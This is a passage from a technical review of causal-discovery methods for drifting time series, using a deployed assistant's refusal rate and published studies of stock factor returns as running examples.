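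Even in the harmless case, drift usually begins with a change in some rule. If the company began advertising abroad, the rule that generates language mix changed, so strict causal stationarity fails for that variable. The test of whether language mix affects refusals depends on the rule for refusals, so this change alone does not invalidate it, but changes in both rules at once can.

### Two unrelated series that step up together

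Let X and Y be independent noise with variance 1, and let both step up by 2 halfway through the log. The step adds a variance of 1 to each series, because every value is now 1 above or 1 below the overall mean:

```
variance of each series  =  1 (noise) + 1 (step)  =  2
covariance               =  1 (step)
correlation              =  1/2
```

PCMCI reduces this correlation but does not remove it. With a maximum lag of one step, it tests X(t−1) against Y(t) while holding three earlier values fixed. Each of those values is a noisy indicator of which half of the log the day falls in. With k such values fixed, the partial correlation is 1/(k + 2), or 0.2 here. In a log of 200 steps, PCMCI would draw a false arrow from X to Y about four times in five, and one from Y to X just as often.

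A longer maximum lag weakens each false link, because with more earlier values it is clearer which half of the log a point falls in. This may be why Runge and colleagues found that PCMCI remained robust when they added a sinusoidal trend to their simulated series, while Lasso lost detection power and produced more false links. But they warn that an unknown common source of nonstationarity can create spurious links. When the source is known, they suggest filtering it out or restricting the analysis to a stable part of the log.

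In the example, filtering subtracts each half's mean, which is the same as conditioning on the half. This brings the correlation down to zero and removes the false link. But each series then has the same mean in both halves, so filtering also removes the shift that the operator wanted to explain.

It would also disappear if X really had caused Y to rise. Compare the unrelated series with a system in which X steps up by 2 and Y equals X plus noise:

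| | X and Y unrelated | Y equals X plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in X | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in Y | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation over the whole log | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Correlation within each half | 0 | 0.71 |

The two rises are identical in both systems. The systems differ in how X and Y vary within each half, when neither is drifting.

### Why one shift is one event

On 1 April, three things were different from March: language mix, index age and model version. Let a be the effect of one point of non-English traffic, b the effect of one day of index age, and c the effect of the new version. The drift gives a single equation:

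```
3  =  10a + 10b + c
```

One equation cannot determine three unknowns. A longer log on either side of the change would give a more precise estimate of the shift of 3, but it would not add a second equation. The 61 days provide only one observation, the shift itself, as evidence about which of the three changes mattered.

Data from other days can help. If daily variation in March shows that a is 0.10 and b is 0.05, then language mix accounts for 1 point and index age for 0.5, which leaves 1.5 points unexplained. The log can't show whether the new version caused this remainder, because version never varied within either month. Any unrecorded change on the same date would fit the data equally well.

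This calculation also assumes that the effects found in March hold for the shift itself, which they might not. In March, the non-English share may have risen on days when existing customers wrote in Spanish, whereas the April rise came from new customers who ask different questions. A share of 30 percent is also far outside March's range, so a curved relationship could go unnoticed. An index that is one day older than usual for a single day may also matter less than one that stays ten days older for a month.

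Multiplying a small daily effect by a large shift also multiplies the error in the estimated effect. If the unexplained noise in refusals has a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of the language effect estimated from 30 days in March is about 0.046. For a ten-point shift, that becomes 0.46 points. Language mix could then account for between about 0.1 and 1.9 points of the drift, even if the causal graph is correct.

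### What repeated or staggered shifts add

A second shift adds a second equation, provided that the inputs move in different proportions. Suppose the version stays the same and the log contains these two shifts:

| | Language mix | Index age | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shift | +10 points | +10 days | +1.5 points |
| Second shift | +10 points | −5 days | +0.75 points |

Language mix moved by the same amount both times, so the difference of 0.75 points comes from the 15-day difference in index age, which is 0.05 points per day. Using that rate in the equation for the first shift gives 0.10 per point of language mix. If both inputs had instead risen by half as much the second time, the second equation would have been half the first, and the two effects could not have been separated.

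Staggering the changes has the same benefit. If the team had switched versions on 1 April and changed the rebuild schedule on 15 April, each step in refusals would have been close in time to a different candidate cause. An unrecorded event could still have happened on either date, but it would have to coincide with both steps to explain both.

Repeated shifts also make coincidence less likely. Suppose an unrelated input is equally likely to rise or fall whenever refusals shift. It will match the direction of one shift half the time, but the directions of five shifts only once in 32. This evidence is weaker when the log contains many inputs, because among 30 unrelated inputs, about one would match all five shifts by chance.

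### Adding time to the graph

*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the change as information instead of filtering it out. Its method, CD-NOD, adds a variable C to the log, set to either the time index or a label for the period. C stands in for whatever unrecorded things changed over time and is not itself a real cause.

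CD-NOD begins by linking every pair of variables, including C. It then removes the link between C and a variable if the two are independent given some set of other variables. A variable that stays linked to C has a changing mechanism. CD-NOD then tests the links among the recorded variables, and these tests can also condition on C.

In the shared-step example, conditioning on C removes the link between X and Y. Both stay linked to C, which implies that each changed separately. If instead Y equals X plus noise, conditioning on X makes Y independent of C, so only X stays linked to C. CD-NOD therefore tests whether the ordinary effect of X is enough to explain the shift in Y, much like the March calculation done by hand.

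In the refusal example, with enough data and no record of the version, CD-NOD would link C to language mix, index age and the refusal rate, but not to prompt length, because length depends on the month only through language. This answers the mechanism question directly, but how much each change contributed has to be calculated separately.

The shift also helps determine the direction of links, much as carry-over does in PCMCI+. Prompt length is unrelated to the month once language mix is fixed, so the arrow must run from language to length. When the mechanisms at both ends of a link change, CD-NOD also assumes that the distribution of a cause and the rule that produces its effect change independently. It measures how strongly these two changes are related under each possible direction and picks the direction where the relation is weaker. Judging whether they are related requires many changes,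 and two months provide only one.

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Any unrecorded common cause is a function of the period label or a smooth function of time, so its value is fixed at any given moment. Huang and colleagues call this pseudo causal sufficiency. Publicity that fades gradually could satisfy it, but random daily news would not.
- Faithfulness holds in the graph that includes the hidden changes.
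- Every variable has some noise of its own.
- The independence test can detect curved relationships with time. The researchers use a kernel-based test and warn that partial correlation may not work well.

A software release is an abrupt change, so a period label suits it better than a time index. But including the recorded version as a variable breaks the noise assumption, because the month determines the version exactly. As with a computed input and its source, CD-NOD could then drop the links from both version and C to refusals, and the graph would not show the new version's effect. The operator would do better to leave version out and use the release notes to interpret a link between C and refusals.

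CD-NOD returns one graph for the whole log. *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023) counts this as a shortcoming, since the method can capture changes in the strength of a link but not links that appear, disappear or reverse. Huang and colleagues do allow links to appear and disappear, but the single graph does not show when each link was present.

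Basic CD-NOD handles same-step links, and Huang and colleagues extend it to lagged ones. *CDANs* (2023) first searches for lagged parents, as PCMCI does, then adds a time variable to find same-step links and changing mechanisms. It too assumes that mechanisms change smoothly. CD-NOTS, another related time-series method, is relevant here mainly because researchers have applied it to factor returns.

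### Learning when the rules changed

When a system switches between a few distinct states, a single graph hides the differences between them. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (Saggioro, de Wiljes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which X raises Y in one state and lowers it by the same amount in the other. A linear version of PCMCI finds no link over the whole log because the effects cancel, but it finds both effects when run separately on each state.

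Their method, Regime-PCMCI or RPCMCI, searches for the states, called regimes, and their graphs together:

1. It assigns time steps to regimes at random.
2. It runs PCMCI on each regime's time steps and fits a linear regression on the parents it finds.
3. It reassigns each time step to the regime whose regression predicts it best, subject to a limit on the number of switches.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the assignment stops changing.

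Because the result can depend on the random start, RPCMCI repeats the procedure many times and keeps the best fit. The analyst chooses the number of regimes and the maximum number of switches. The method assumes that each regime lasts for a while and that PCMCI's assumptions, including causal sufficiency, hold within each regime.

Saggioro and colleagues tested RPCMCI on pairs of series with 3,000 time steps and about 40 switches between two regimes, and gave it the correct number of regimes and switches. When the regimes differed in a link's direction, lag or sign, RPCMCI put only 3 to 6 percent of time steps in the wrong regime. When they differed only in the strength of an effect, it put 43 percent in the wrong regime, barely better than chance. It also missed 19 percent of the links in that test, compared with 2 percent when PCMCI was given the true regimes.

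That failure matters for deployed models. In the refusal example, the new version changes only the strength of an effect, and the change is much smaller than in the simulation, where a series' dependence on its own past fell from 0.8 to 0.1. The simulated regimes also did not differ in the average level of any series, although a change in that level is usually what an operator notices first.

The method did better on a real system that switches often. From 1,740 months of data on Pacific temperatures and Indian rainfall, it found a link from the Pacific to rainfall in only one of two regimes. It assigned 70 percent of the months from June to September to that regime, which fits the Pacific's known influence on the summer monsoon. But the data covered 145 summers, whereas a model release typically produces one switch, after which the old regime never returns.

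An operator also usually knows the release date, so the method doesn't have to infer it. Splitting the log at that date and running PCMCI on each part avoids mixing the rules from before and after the release, but each part is short. With 30 days of data and a couple of conditioning variables, a test reliably detects only partial correlations above about 0.5. Telling an effect of 0.10 from one of 0.15 would take roughly 390 days of data on each side of the release, given the daily variation and noise assumed above.

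### Comparing several deployments

If the same assistant runs at several sites, the operator can compare sites on the same day as well as days at the same site. Suppose two sites see the same changes in language mix and index age, but only one gets the new version in April:

| | Rise in refusals, March to April |
|---|---|
| Site with the new version | 3.0 points |
| Site with the old version | 1.5 points |
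| Difference | 1.5 points |

The difference is the version's effect on April's traffic, if the two sites would otherwise have drifted in the same way. This is the best use of a staggered rollout, because any influence the sites share cancels out, including events nobody logged.

J-PCMCI+, the method in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, builds this kind of comparison into PCMCI+. It distinguishes ordinary variables from context variables, which affect the system from outside. Temporal contexts, such as worldwide news, vary over time but are the same at every site, while spatial contexts, such as a site's industry, differ between sites but stay constant. To account for unrecorded contexts, J-PCMCI+ adds a label for the time step and another for the site.

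With a linear test, conditioning on the time label means subtracting the average over all sites at each time step, and conditioning on the site label means subtracting each site's own average, as in economists' fixed-effects regressions. Unlike CD-NOD, J-PCMCI+ does not need the hidden context to change smoothly. But the time label requires several sites, because with only one, subtracting the average at each time step would leave nothing to analyse. If every site switches version on the same day, the subtraction removes the version's effect along with everything else that happened that day.

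J-PCMCI+ also deals with the problem that a label fully determines a recorded context. It first looks for links from recorded contexts while ignoring the labels, then tests whether the labels explain anything more, and finally tests links among the ordinary variables.

The method still assumes that no unrecorded context affects both a recorded context and an ordinary variable. This assumption would be a problem for the April shift. If the analyst enters version as a temporal context, it will be associated with language mix, because both changed on the same date. J-PCMCI+ assumes that contexts affect the system, so it would draw an arrow from version to language mix.

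With enough sites and enough time steps, J-PCMCI+ recovers the right links among the ordinary variables, even if all the contexts are unrecorded. However, more sites cannot make up for very short logs. In simulations with ten time steps per site, false links persisted as the number of sites grew. Fixed-effects regressions are known to have this bias, which arises because an average over so few steps contains too much of each step's own noise.

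### Windows and newer methods

Running PCMCI on successive windows of the log and comparing the graphs produces changes that did not happen, although it seems like the simplest way to find real ones. A constant link with a partial correlation of 0.3 would reach significance in only about a third of 30-day windows, so the graphs for two successive months would differ on that link 45 percent of the time even though nothing had changed. Testing directly whether the effect differs between the windows avoids this mistake but needs a lot of data, as the 390-day figure shows.

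Huang and colleagues list the same weaknesses for windowed methods in general: noisy estimates, missed links and too many tests. Longer windows reduce the noise but are more likely to straddle a change. Barboza and colleagues also cite Gower-Winter and colleagues (2026), who found that the way an analyst divides a stream into windows can itself make the stream appear to drift.

More recent methods make narrower assumptions about how mechanisms change. PCMCI-Omega (2023) assumes that they vary periodically, which could suit an assistant whose weekend customers differ from its weekday ones. JIT-LiNGAM (2023) fits a separate linear model around each observation, so its graph can change continuously. Causal-RuLSIF (2025) exploits changes in mechanisms by comparing probability densities. Komnick and colleagues (2025) start from a drift that someone has already detected and attribute it to particular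 mechanisms, which is closer to what an operator wants. Under all of these assumptions, a simultaneous shift in several inputs still counts as only one event.

### Five kinds of drift

Barboza and colleagues classify drift by its causal origin. They study a stream of records in which a model predicts a target from the other variables. If the refusal rate takes the place of the target, the five kinds look like this:

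| Kind of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The distribution of a variable with no recorded causes | More customers write in other languages |
| Endogenous | The rule for a variable between the first causes and the target | New code leaves the index older under the same rebuild schedule |
| Target | The rule for the target itself | An unlogged version refuses more prompts |
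| Confounder | A common cause of an input and the target | A product launch brings new customers and new questions |
| Structural | Which variables cause which | A new filter starts to use prompt length |

The first and fourth kinds do not change the rule for refusals, so pooling can still recover the effects on refusals if the log includes the variable that changed. Target drift invalidates the pooled estimate, and structural drift can violate even the weak form of causal stationarity, which requires only that the same links persist. Endogenous drift makes the estimates for the variable whose rule changed unreliable. As with the mechanism question, how a change is classified depends on whether the team logged the model version.

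Barboza and colleagues built CaDrift to test whether different kinds of drift have different measurable effects. It generates data from a known causal graph and changes chosen parts of the graph at scheduled times. They simulated ten streams for each kind of drift on each of three graphs. Each stream had 20,000 records, with an abrupt change every 2,000. They tracked how far the input distribution had moved from the original, how much the fitted relation between inputs and target had changed, and how accurately a continuously updated decision tree predicted the target.

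Target drift was the easiest to recognise, because the relation changed while the inputs did not. Structural drift had no consistent pattern. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all moved both measures, and differed mainly in how much accuracy fell. The loss was low to moderate for exogenous drift, moderate for confounder drift, and moderate to high for endogenous drift. Barboza and colleagues describe the patterns as distinct, but an operator could hardly tell these three kinds apart on these measures, because their ranges overlap.

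Exogenous drift changed the measured relation between inputs and target even though it leaves every downstream rule intact, probably because the researchers estimated that relation with a simple classifier refitted in each window. When the inputs move to a new region, such a classifier can fit a different line to the same curve. A monitoring system that refits a simple model every week could likewise raise a false alarm that the assistant's rule has changed.

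The simulations also show how a change can stay hidden. In one graph, some of the inputs were effects of the target. Target drift barely reduced accuracy there under linear rules, because the tree could still predict the target from those effects. For the assistant, reply length might be such an effect, since refusals are usually short. A model that predicts refusals from reply length would stay accurate even if the assistant began refusing far more often.

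When two kinds of drift happened together, their effects mostly added together. Target drift combined with exogenous drift still shifted the inputs, and accuracy fell further than under exogenous drift alone. This pattern helps to detect a compound change but not to separate its sources, a task Barboza and colleagues leave to future work. The refusal example combines a new rule with shifts in language mix and index age, so it is a compound change.

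They also say that a recognisable trace does not identify the mechanism that changed. Identifying it from observations may require causal sufficiency, faithfulness and independently changing mechanisms, which real deployments rarely satisfy. They suggest adding other information, such as data from interventions. For the assistant, rerunning March's prompts and index through both versions would provide such data.

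## What has causal discovery found on factor returns?

Investors also try to explain a changing output by many interdependent inputs, and they have decades of daily data. A factor return is the return of a portfolio built to capture one stock characteristic. The value factor, for example, holds stocks that are cheap relative to their companies' book value and bets against expensive ones. Researchers have proposed so many factors that economists call them a "factor zoo" (Howard, Lohre and Mudde, *Causal Network Representations in Factor Investing*, 2024). Factor returns resemble a deployed model's inputs because several measure nearly the same thing, the same news moves many of them at once, and their relationships change over the years.

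### The closest tests of PCMCI

No published study appears to have run PCMCI on a set of factor returns, though a few have done something similar. Oliveira, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Inspired Models for Financial Time Series Forecasting*, used PCMCI and several other methods to choose predictors for the monthly return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The return of the whole market usually counts as a factor, but the candidate causes were economic indicators such as housing and interest rates, not other factors. The researchers judged the methods by their forecasts, and good forecasts are only weak evidence that the chosen predictors cause the return. As a group, the causal methods were about as accurate as the non-causal benchmark and used fewer predictors.

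*Temporal Latent Variable Structural Causal Model for Causal Discovery under External Interferences* (2025) uses a benchmark of 25 stock portfolios, in which three factors plus an error term determine each portfolio's return. Each dataset covers 4,000 days, and the researchers hid one or two variables. PCMCI had low precision, meaning that many of the links it reported were false. LPCMCI, the version that allows for unrecorded causes, had produced no result after a month of computing. The benchmark tests for the effects of factors on portfolios, but not for the effects of factors on one another.

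What researchers have found on factor returns therefore comes from other algorithms, chiefly VAR-LiNGAM, CD-NOTS, PC and DYNOTEARS.

### Eleven factors over 29 years

*The Evolving Causal Structure of Equity Risk Factors* (D'Acunto and Bonchi, 2021) uses the longest record, which covers 11 factors for US stocks on 7,306 trading days from 1991 to 2019. The paper divides this record into 111 overlapping 18-month windows, starting three months apart, and runs VAR-LiNGAM on each.

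VAR-LiNGAM first regresses each factor on the recent past of all 11. A statistical criterion set the maximum lag at one day in every window. The algorithm then looks for same-day links in the residuals, using the idea that a cause is independent of what remains of its effect after the effect is regressed on it. It places the factor that best fits this description of a cause first in the causal order, removes its influence from the others, and repeats. The researchers kept only the links that remained significant across 5,000 resampled versions of each window.

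Two of the factors, CMA and R-IA, each compare companies that invest cautiously with companies that invest aggressively. Their returns have a correlation of about 0.90 on the same day and a much lower one at any lag. At that correlation, separating two weak effects takes about five times as much data as it would if the factors were uncorrelated.

The estimated number of causal links fell by about 11 percent every 18 months, which compounds to a loss of nearly nine-tenths over 29 years. The decline was in lagged links, and D'Acunto and Bonchi suggest that more sophisticated investors now react faster, so effects that once appeared the next day now appear the same day. Stale prices could produce a similar pattern. If a stock did not trade in the afternoon, its closing price did not reflect that afternoon's news, which showed up in the next day's return instead. More frequent trading would remove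 such links even if investors had not changed how they respond to news.

The researchers found more causal links between factors when investors were more fearful. They measured fear with the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect US stocks to be. When their measure rose by one standard deviation, the number of links rose by about 19 percent, and the number of links from the market factor rose by almost 55 percent. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the market factor affected 9 of the 11 factors. Correlation networks built from the same data lost almost 4 percent of their links for the same rise in fear.

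A denser graph need not mean that the factors have begun to affect one another in new ways. Suppose yesterday's market return always affects another factor with a coefficient of 0.1, and the two have equally large daily noise. A test on one window of about 378 days would detect this link roughly half the time. If the market's noise doubled and the other factor's noise stayed the same, the test would detect the link about 97 percent of the time, with the same coefficient. Crises make the market more volatile, so some of the extra links may have existed earlier without being detected.

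The overlap between windows also makes the trends look more certain than they are. Each window shares 15 of its 18 months with the next, and 29 years contain only about 19 non-overlapping windows. The researchers fitted the trends with an ordinary Poisson regression, which treats all 111 link counts as independent. The fall in lagged links is so large that it would probably remain significant after correcting for the overlap, but the association with fear is less certain.

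A typical window had about 45 same-day correlations, yet VAR-LiNGAM found almost no same-day causal links until recent years. The resampling step may explain this. If two factors are closely related but the estimated direction of the link flips from one resample to the next, neither direction is significant often enough to be kept, and the graph shows no link. PCMCI+ would report such a pair as linked without a direction. The correlation between CMA and R-IA may also come from the prices of the many stocks they both hold, rather than from either factor affecting the other. VAR-LiNGAM assumes that no such unrecorded common cause exists.

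### What changes when time is a variable

*Causal Discovery in Financial Markets* (Sadeghi, Gopal and Fesanghary, 2023) introduced CD-NOTS, which adapts CD-NOD to time series. Both methods treat a link between a series and time as a sign that the series' mechanism changed. They differ mainly in what they hold fixed when testing for that link.

Suppose that refusals depend on both today's and yesterday's language mix, and that only the language mix drifts. If a test holds only today's mix fixed, refusals still depend on the month, because the month carries information about yesterday's mix. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, the lagged extension of CD-NOD that Huang and colleagues proposed holds only today's mix fixed, so it would wrongly conclude that the rule for refusals had changed. CD-NOTS can also hold yesterday's mix fixed, which removes the false link from time to refusals.

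The researchers compared CD-NOTS with PCMCI on simulated data from 350 random graphs, with 3 to 15 series and 50 to 1,000 time steps. The links could be linear or curved. PCMCI had better recall, the share of true links that a method finds, but much lower precision. CD-NOTS had the higher F-score, which combines the two measures:

```
F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

In a hypothetical case with 100 true links, one method finds 90 of them but also reports 90 false ones, for an F-score of 0.64. Another finds 70 and reports 10 false ones, for an F-score of 0.78. Someone who can easily test every reported link might still prefer the first method, because it misses fewer true links.

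PCMCI's low precision may come partly from the choice of version. The comparison used the original PCMCI, which does not model links between variables within the same time step, while CD-NOTS does. If the simulated systems contained such links, PCMCI could easily have reported false lagged links in their place. PCMCI+ would have been a fairer comparison because it also allows same-step links.

In the simulations, CD-NOTS worked best with linear partial correlation as its independence test when there were fewer than about 200 time steps, even though many of the true links were nonlinear. More flexible tests needed more data to outperform it.

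Sadeghi and colleagues then applied CD-NOTS to daily returns from 2000 to 2022 for Apple's stock and five factors that the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French defined: the market, size, value, profitability and investment. For these data they used a kernel-based test, which can detect almost any form of dependence. They ran the analysis with and without time as a variable.

Adding time as a variable removed some lagged links but changed only one same-day link. Time was linked to all five factors and to Apple. The researchers conclude that changes in the system explain the dependence across days better than lagged influence does. They find Apple's link to time plausible because its business changed greatly over those 22 years, which changed how the stock related to the factors.

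Volatility could also explain the lagged links that vanished. All six series go through calm and turbulent periods, often at the same time. If two series have no effect on each other but their standard deviations both double in the same half of the record, their returns are uncorrelated, but their squared returns have a correlation of about 0.12. A general test would easily detect this dependence in more than 5,000 days of data, even with one series delayed by a day. Conditioning on time makes the test compare days from the same period, which largely removes the dependence.

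### Do the factors drive Apple's returns?

In the CD-NOTS graph, the market and investment are the only factors that directly cause Apple's returns. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) studied the same six series over nearly the same period (5,786 trading days) and found no convincing evidence that the factors drive Apple's returns.

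FlowMSM first sorts the days into regimes. A neural network learns how each regime generates a day's returns from the previous day's, and the method assigns each day to the regime that best explains it. Another algorithm then searches for causal links within each regime. Methods such as RPCMCI search for regimes and links together, so a mistake in one can distort the other. FlowMSM avoids this by separating the two steps.

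FlowMSM could use up to five regimes but assigned nearly all the days to two. One covers calm periods and the other covers turbulent ones, including the end of the dot-com boom, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. The regimes match the rises and falls of the VIX well, even though the VIX was not part of the data.

The links within the regimes depended heavily on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Calm markets | Turbulent markets |
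|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS, which fits linear same-day and lagged links together and penalises extra ones | No links | Several links |
| Rhino, which uses neural networks to fit curved links | No links | So many links that the graph is hard to interpret |
| VAR-LiNGAM | Mostly same-day links | Mostly same-day links |

In these graphs, few links pointed to Apple, and many same-day links connected the factors to one another. The researchers had expected factors to affect Apple and not the reverse. They had also expected few lagged links in calm markets, because traders should already have used any information in yesterday's prices. The results only partly supported these expectations. With monthly data, which left 276 time steps, the researchers could not interpret the results of any method.

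RPCMCI gave no result on this dataset because it needed too much memory. FlowMSM was combined with PCMCI+, but only on simulated data.

CD-NOTS and FlowMSM thus lead to different conclusions from nearly identical data, and nobody knows the true graph. The link from the market to Apple is also partly arithmetic, because Apple is in the market portfolio and a rise in its price raises the market's return by definition. An arrow from the market to Apple could reflect investors buying all stocks at once, Apple's weight in the portfolio, or both.

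### A control variable that reverses the answer

The choice of which variables to hold fixed can change the sign of an estimated effect. López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, ran the PC algorithm on daily factor returns from 85 risk models by Barra, which supplies such models for many countries' stock markets. PC, the basis for PCMCI's first stage, does not use the order of the days, so its graphs contain no lags. The researchers built one graph per model and combined them, keeping links that appeared in at least a third of the graphs.

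In the model for India, they regressed the liquidity factor, which captures how often a stock changes hands, on the residual-volatility factor and got a coefficient of 0.082. When they added the beta factor, which captures how strongly stocks move with the market, the coefficient on residual volatility became −0.036 and the adjusted R² rose from 0.7 to 7.7 percent. An analyst who chose controls by model fit would have kept beta and reported a negative effect.

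López de Prado and Zoonekynd consider the negative coefficient wrong because in their graph beta is a collider, a common effect of the other two factors. But a reversed sign does not itself reveal a collider. Suppose three standardised series have these correlations:

```
X and Y: 0.08        X and Z: 0.40        Y and Z: 0.30

coefficient of X for Y, ignoring Z       =  0.08
coefficient of X for Y, holding Z fixed  =  (0.08 − 0.40 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.40²)  =  −0.05
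```

The causal effect of X on Y is 0.08 if X affects Y and both affect Z, but −0.05 if Z affects both X and Y. Both systems can produce exactly these correlations, so we cannot tell from the three series alone which coefficient is correct. Because all three pairs are linked, PC cannot apply its collider rule to these series and has to infer the directions from their links to other factors.

The case for treating beta as a collider therefore depends on the rest of the graph being correct. PC could not determine the direction of the links between size and liquidity or between size and residual volatility, and those are the two factors in the Indian regression. The regression cannot resolve this, though economic knowledge might.

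López de Prado and Zoonekynd list 26 reversals like this one. Most models appear in a long-term and a short-term version with identical figures, so the list contains only 13 different cases. Some reversals are tiny, such as a coefficient that goes from 0.0003 to −0.0003, and the list gives no standard errors. They offer the list as illustration, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

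They also give an example with more than one control. To explain the growth factor, they recommend controlling for its causes in the graph, such as momentum and leverage, and leaving out its effects, such as earnings yield. They recommend this even though including the effects raised the adjusted R² in the US model from 7.8 to 8.5 percent.

### Has anyone checked a graph by intervention?

None of these studies checked its factor graph against an intervention. According to *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024), the real aim of a factor model is to predict how returns would respond if someone changed a factor. But Sadeghi and colleagues say that experiments of this kind are often infeasible, if not impossible, in finance, and they judge a graph by whether its assumptions are realistic. D'Acunto and Bonchi mention simulated interventions only as future work, for stress-testing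 portfolios. Those simulations would use the estimated graph, so they could not test whether it is correct.

It is unclear what intervening on a factor would mean. The value factor's return summarises the price changes of hundreds of stocks. Someone could raise it by buying cheap stocks or by selling expensive ones, and the two might affect the momentum factor differently.

D'Acunto and Bonchi tested whether the causal links around a factor changed after researchers published it. Investors can start to trade on a factor once it is published, which might alter its relation to the others. They found no significant change. This test is the closest they come to using an outside event, but it does not show whether the graph was correct before publication.

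Other researchers judge causal graphs by investment results. Tang (2024), in *Trading with Time Series Causal Discovery*, used VAR-LiNGAM to select predictors for hundreds of individual stocks, and the resulting trades earned more than trades based only on each stock's own past. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from causal discovery and how much from using other stocks' data. A more informative control would have selected the same number of predictors by correlation. Howard and colleagues compared causal networks of stocks, built with DYNOTEARS, with traditional approaches, and the causal networks sometimes did better but not consistently.

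*Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (Muthu, 2026) shows how a graph can seem useful for reasons unrelated to causation. The study applied DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM to 99 US stocks from 2007 to 2024 and used the graphs in a standard method for dividing money among stocks. Replacing correlations with a causal graph did not improve the Sharpe ratio, which is return per unit of risk.

Muthu then separated the effect of knowing which stocks are linked from the effect of knowing the links' directions. With the DYNOTEARS graphs, using the links alone made the portfolios perform slightly worse, and adding the directions reversed most or all of that decline. But subtracting the market's movement from every stock, without any graph, worked about as well as using the directions. None of the differences was statistically significant after Muthu corrected for the number of methods tried.

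The table lists the algorithm behind each result and how the researchers assessed it.

| Study | Algorithm | Data | Main way of judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Acunto and Bonchi | VAR-LiNGAM | 11 US factors | Resampling and comparison with correlations |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | CD-NOTS | 5 US factors and Apple | Simulations and tests of assumptions |
| Hulsman and colleagues | FlowMSM with DYNOTEARS, Rhino or VAR-LiNGAM | 5 US factors and Apple | Agreement with market theory |
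| López de Prado and Zoonekynd | PC | Factors from 85 Barra models | Effect of controls on coefficients |
| Oliveira and colleagues | PCMCI and others | US market return and economic indicators | Forecasts and trading results |
| Muthu | DYNOTEARS and VAR-LiNGAM | 99 US stocks | Portfolio performance |
| Howard and colleagues | DYNOTEARS | S&P 500 stocks | Portfolio performance |
| Tang | Mainly VAR-LiNGAM | US and Chinese stocks | Trading profit |

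An algorithm's output can be checked against the true causal relations in simulated data, but not in market data, where they are unknown. In *Causal Discovery Algorithms in Factor Investing*, Alameri simulated stock returns with chosen causal relations among six factors and tested PC and other algorithms on them, then moved to real factor data. The simulation shows whether an algorithm works on the simulated system, but its relevance to real factors depends on how closely it resembles a market.

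### What carries over to a deployed model

An operator may well have two series that are near-copies, like the two investment factors. For example, one team might estimate language mix from the text of the prompts, and another from customers' account settings. The operator should merge such series or drop one before running an algorithm.

The conflicting results for Apple are a reason to run more than one algorithm on the same log. If only one finds a causal link from index age to refusals, the operator should investigate the link before accepting it. Agreement would be better evidence, though algorithms can also agree because they share a false assumption, such as causal sufficiency.

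The graphs are denser during market stress, which is another reason not to compare graphs from different months. During a product launch, the language mix might vary widely from day to day, and an arrow from language mix to refusals might appear for the first time even though the assistant responds to each prompt as it did before.

The reversed coefficients show the risk of choosing controls by how well a regression fits. Adding average reply length to a regression for the refusal rate would probably improve the fit more than adding any upstream input. But reply length is an effect of refusals, so controlling for it could shrink or reverse the estimated effect of language mix. The operator has an advantage over the investor here, because the pipeline's order shows that reply length comes after the decision to refuse.

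Muthu's comparison suggests an easy check on any elaborate analysis. If several sites run the same assistant, the operator can subtract the average refusal rate across all sites from one site's rate and see how much of that site's drift remains. When a simple calculation like this explains the drift as well as a causal graph does, the graph's extra assumptions are not justified.

### Where the comparison fails

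An operator can send April's prompts through March's version of the assistant, whereas nobody can rerun the 2008 crisis with a different value factor. The comparison with markets holds better for the causes of the inputs, since no one can replay April without an advertising campaign to see which customers would still have written in.

Interventions are also easier to define in software. If the team sets a filter threshold or rebuilds the index, everyone will agree on what changed. An intervention on a daily average such as language mix is harder to define, as it is for a factor return, because the team could change the average either by attracting some customers or by losing others.

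If yesterday's return on the value factor reliably predicted today's return on momentum, investors would trade on the pattern until prices adjusted within the same day, which would remove the lagged link. Lagged links in a deployed model aren't removed this way, because nobody profits from predicting that an old index will make the model refuse more often tomorrow. The scarcity of lagged links in recent factor data is therefore weak evidence of how many an operator should expect to find.

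Factor returns also tend to be less autocorrelated than a deployed model's logs. A return measures a change in price, and daily returns usually have little correlation with the previous day's. Logs often contain levels, such as the age of an index or the share of new customers, which carry over from one day to the next. PCMCI's main advantage is that it handles autocorrelation, so even a direct test on factor returns would leave much of its appeal for logs untested.

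The factor studies had far more data than most operators will have. D'Acunto and Bonchi used 18 months of data for each graph, and the links still changed considerably from one window to the next.

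## How is a causal graph turned into shares of a drift?

PCMCI estimates arrows, their lags and the strength of each link from the whole log. Dividing a drift among its sources also requires comparing two periods, which PCMCI does not do. The analyst has to work out what the output would have been if only some of the mechanisms had changed. Budhathoki and colleagues published a general method for this in 2021. They assume that the analyst knows the causal graph, that the graph is the same in both periods, and that any mechanism can change without the others.

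### Swapping mechanisms

Under the causal Markov condition, the joint distribution of the recorded variables is a product with one factor per variable:

```
P(x₁, …, xₙ)  =  P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)
```

Each factor is a mechanism. The analyst estimates every mechanism once from each period, then builds hybrid systems that use the new version of some mechanisms and the old version of the rest. Each hybrid implies a distribution for the output.

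The A, B, Y system shows how this works. Suppose PCMCI has found its links correctly, and two of the three rules change between the periods:

```
           before                         after
A(t)  =  0.2 + 0.8 A(t−1) + noise       0.6 + 0.8 A(t−1) + noise
B(t)  =  0.7 A(t−1) + noise             0.7 A(t−1) + noise
Y(t)  =  0.5 B(t−1) + noise             0.8 B(t−1) + noise
```

The larger constant raises the mean of A from 1 to 3. The mean of B therefore rises from 0.7 to 2.1, and the mean of Y from 0.35 to 1.68. The drift to explain is 1.33.

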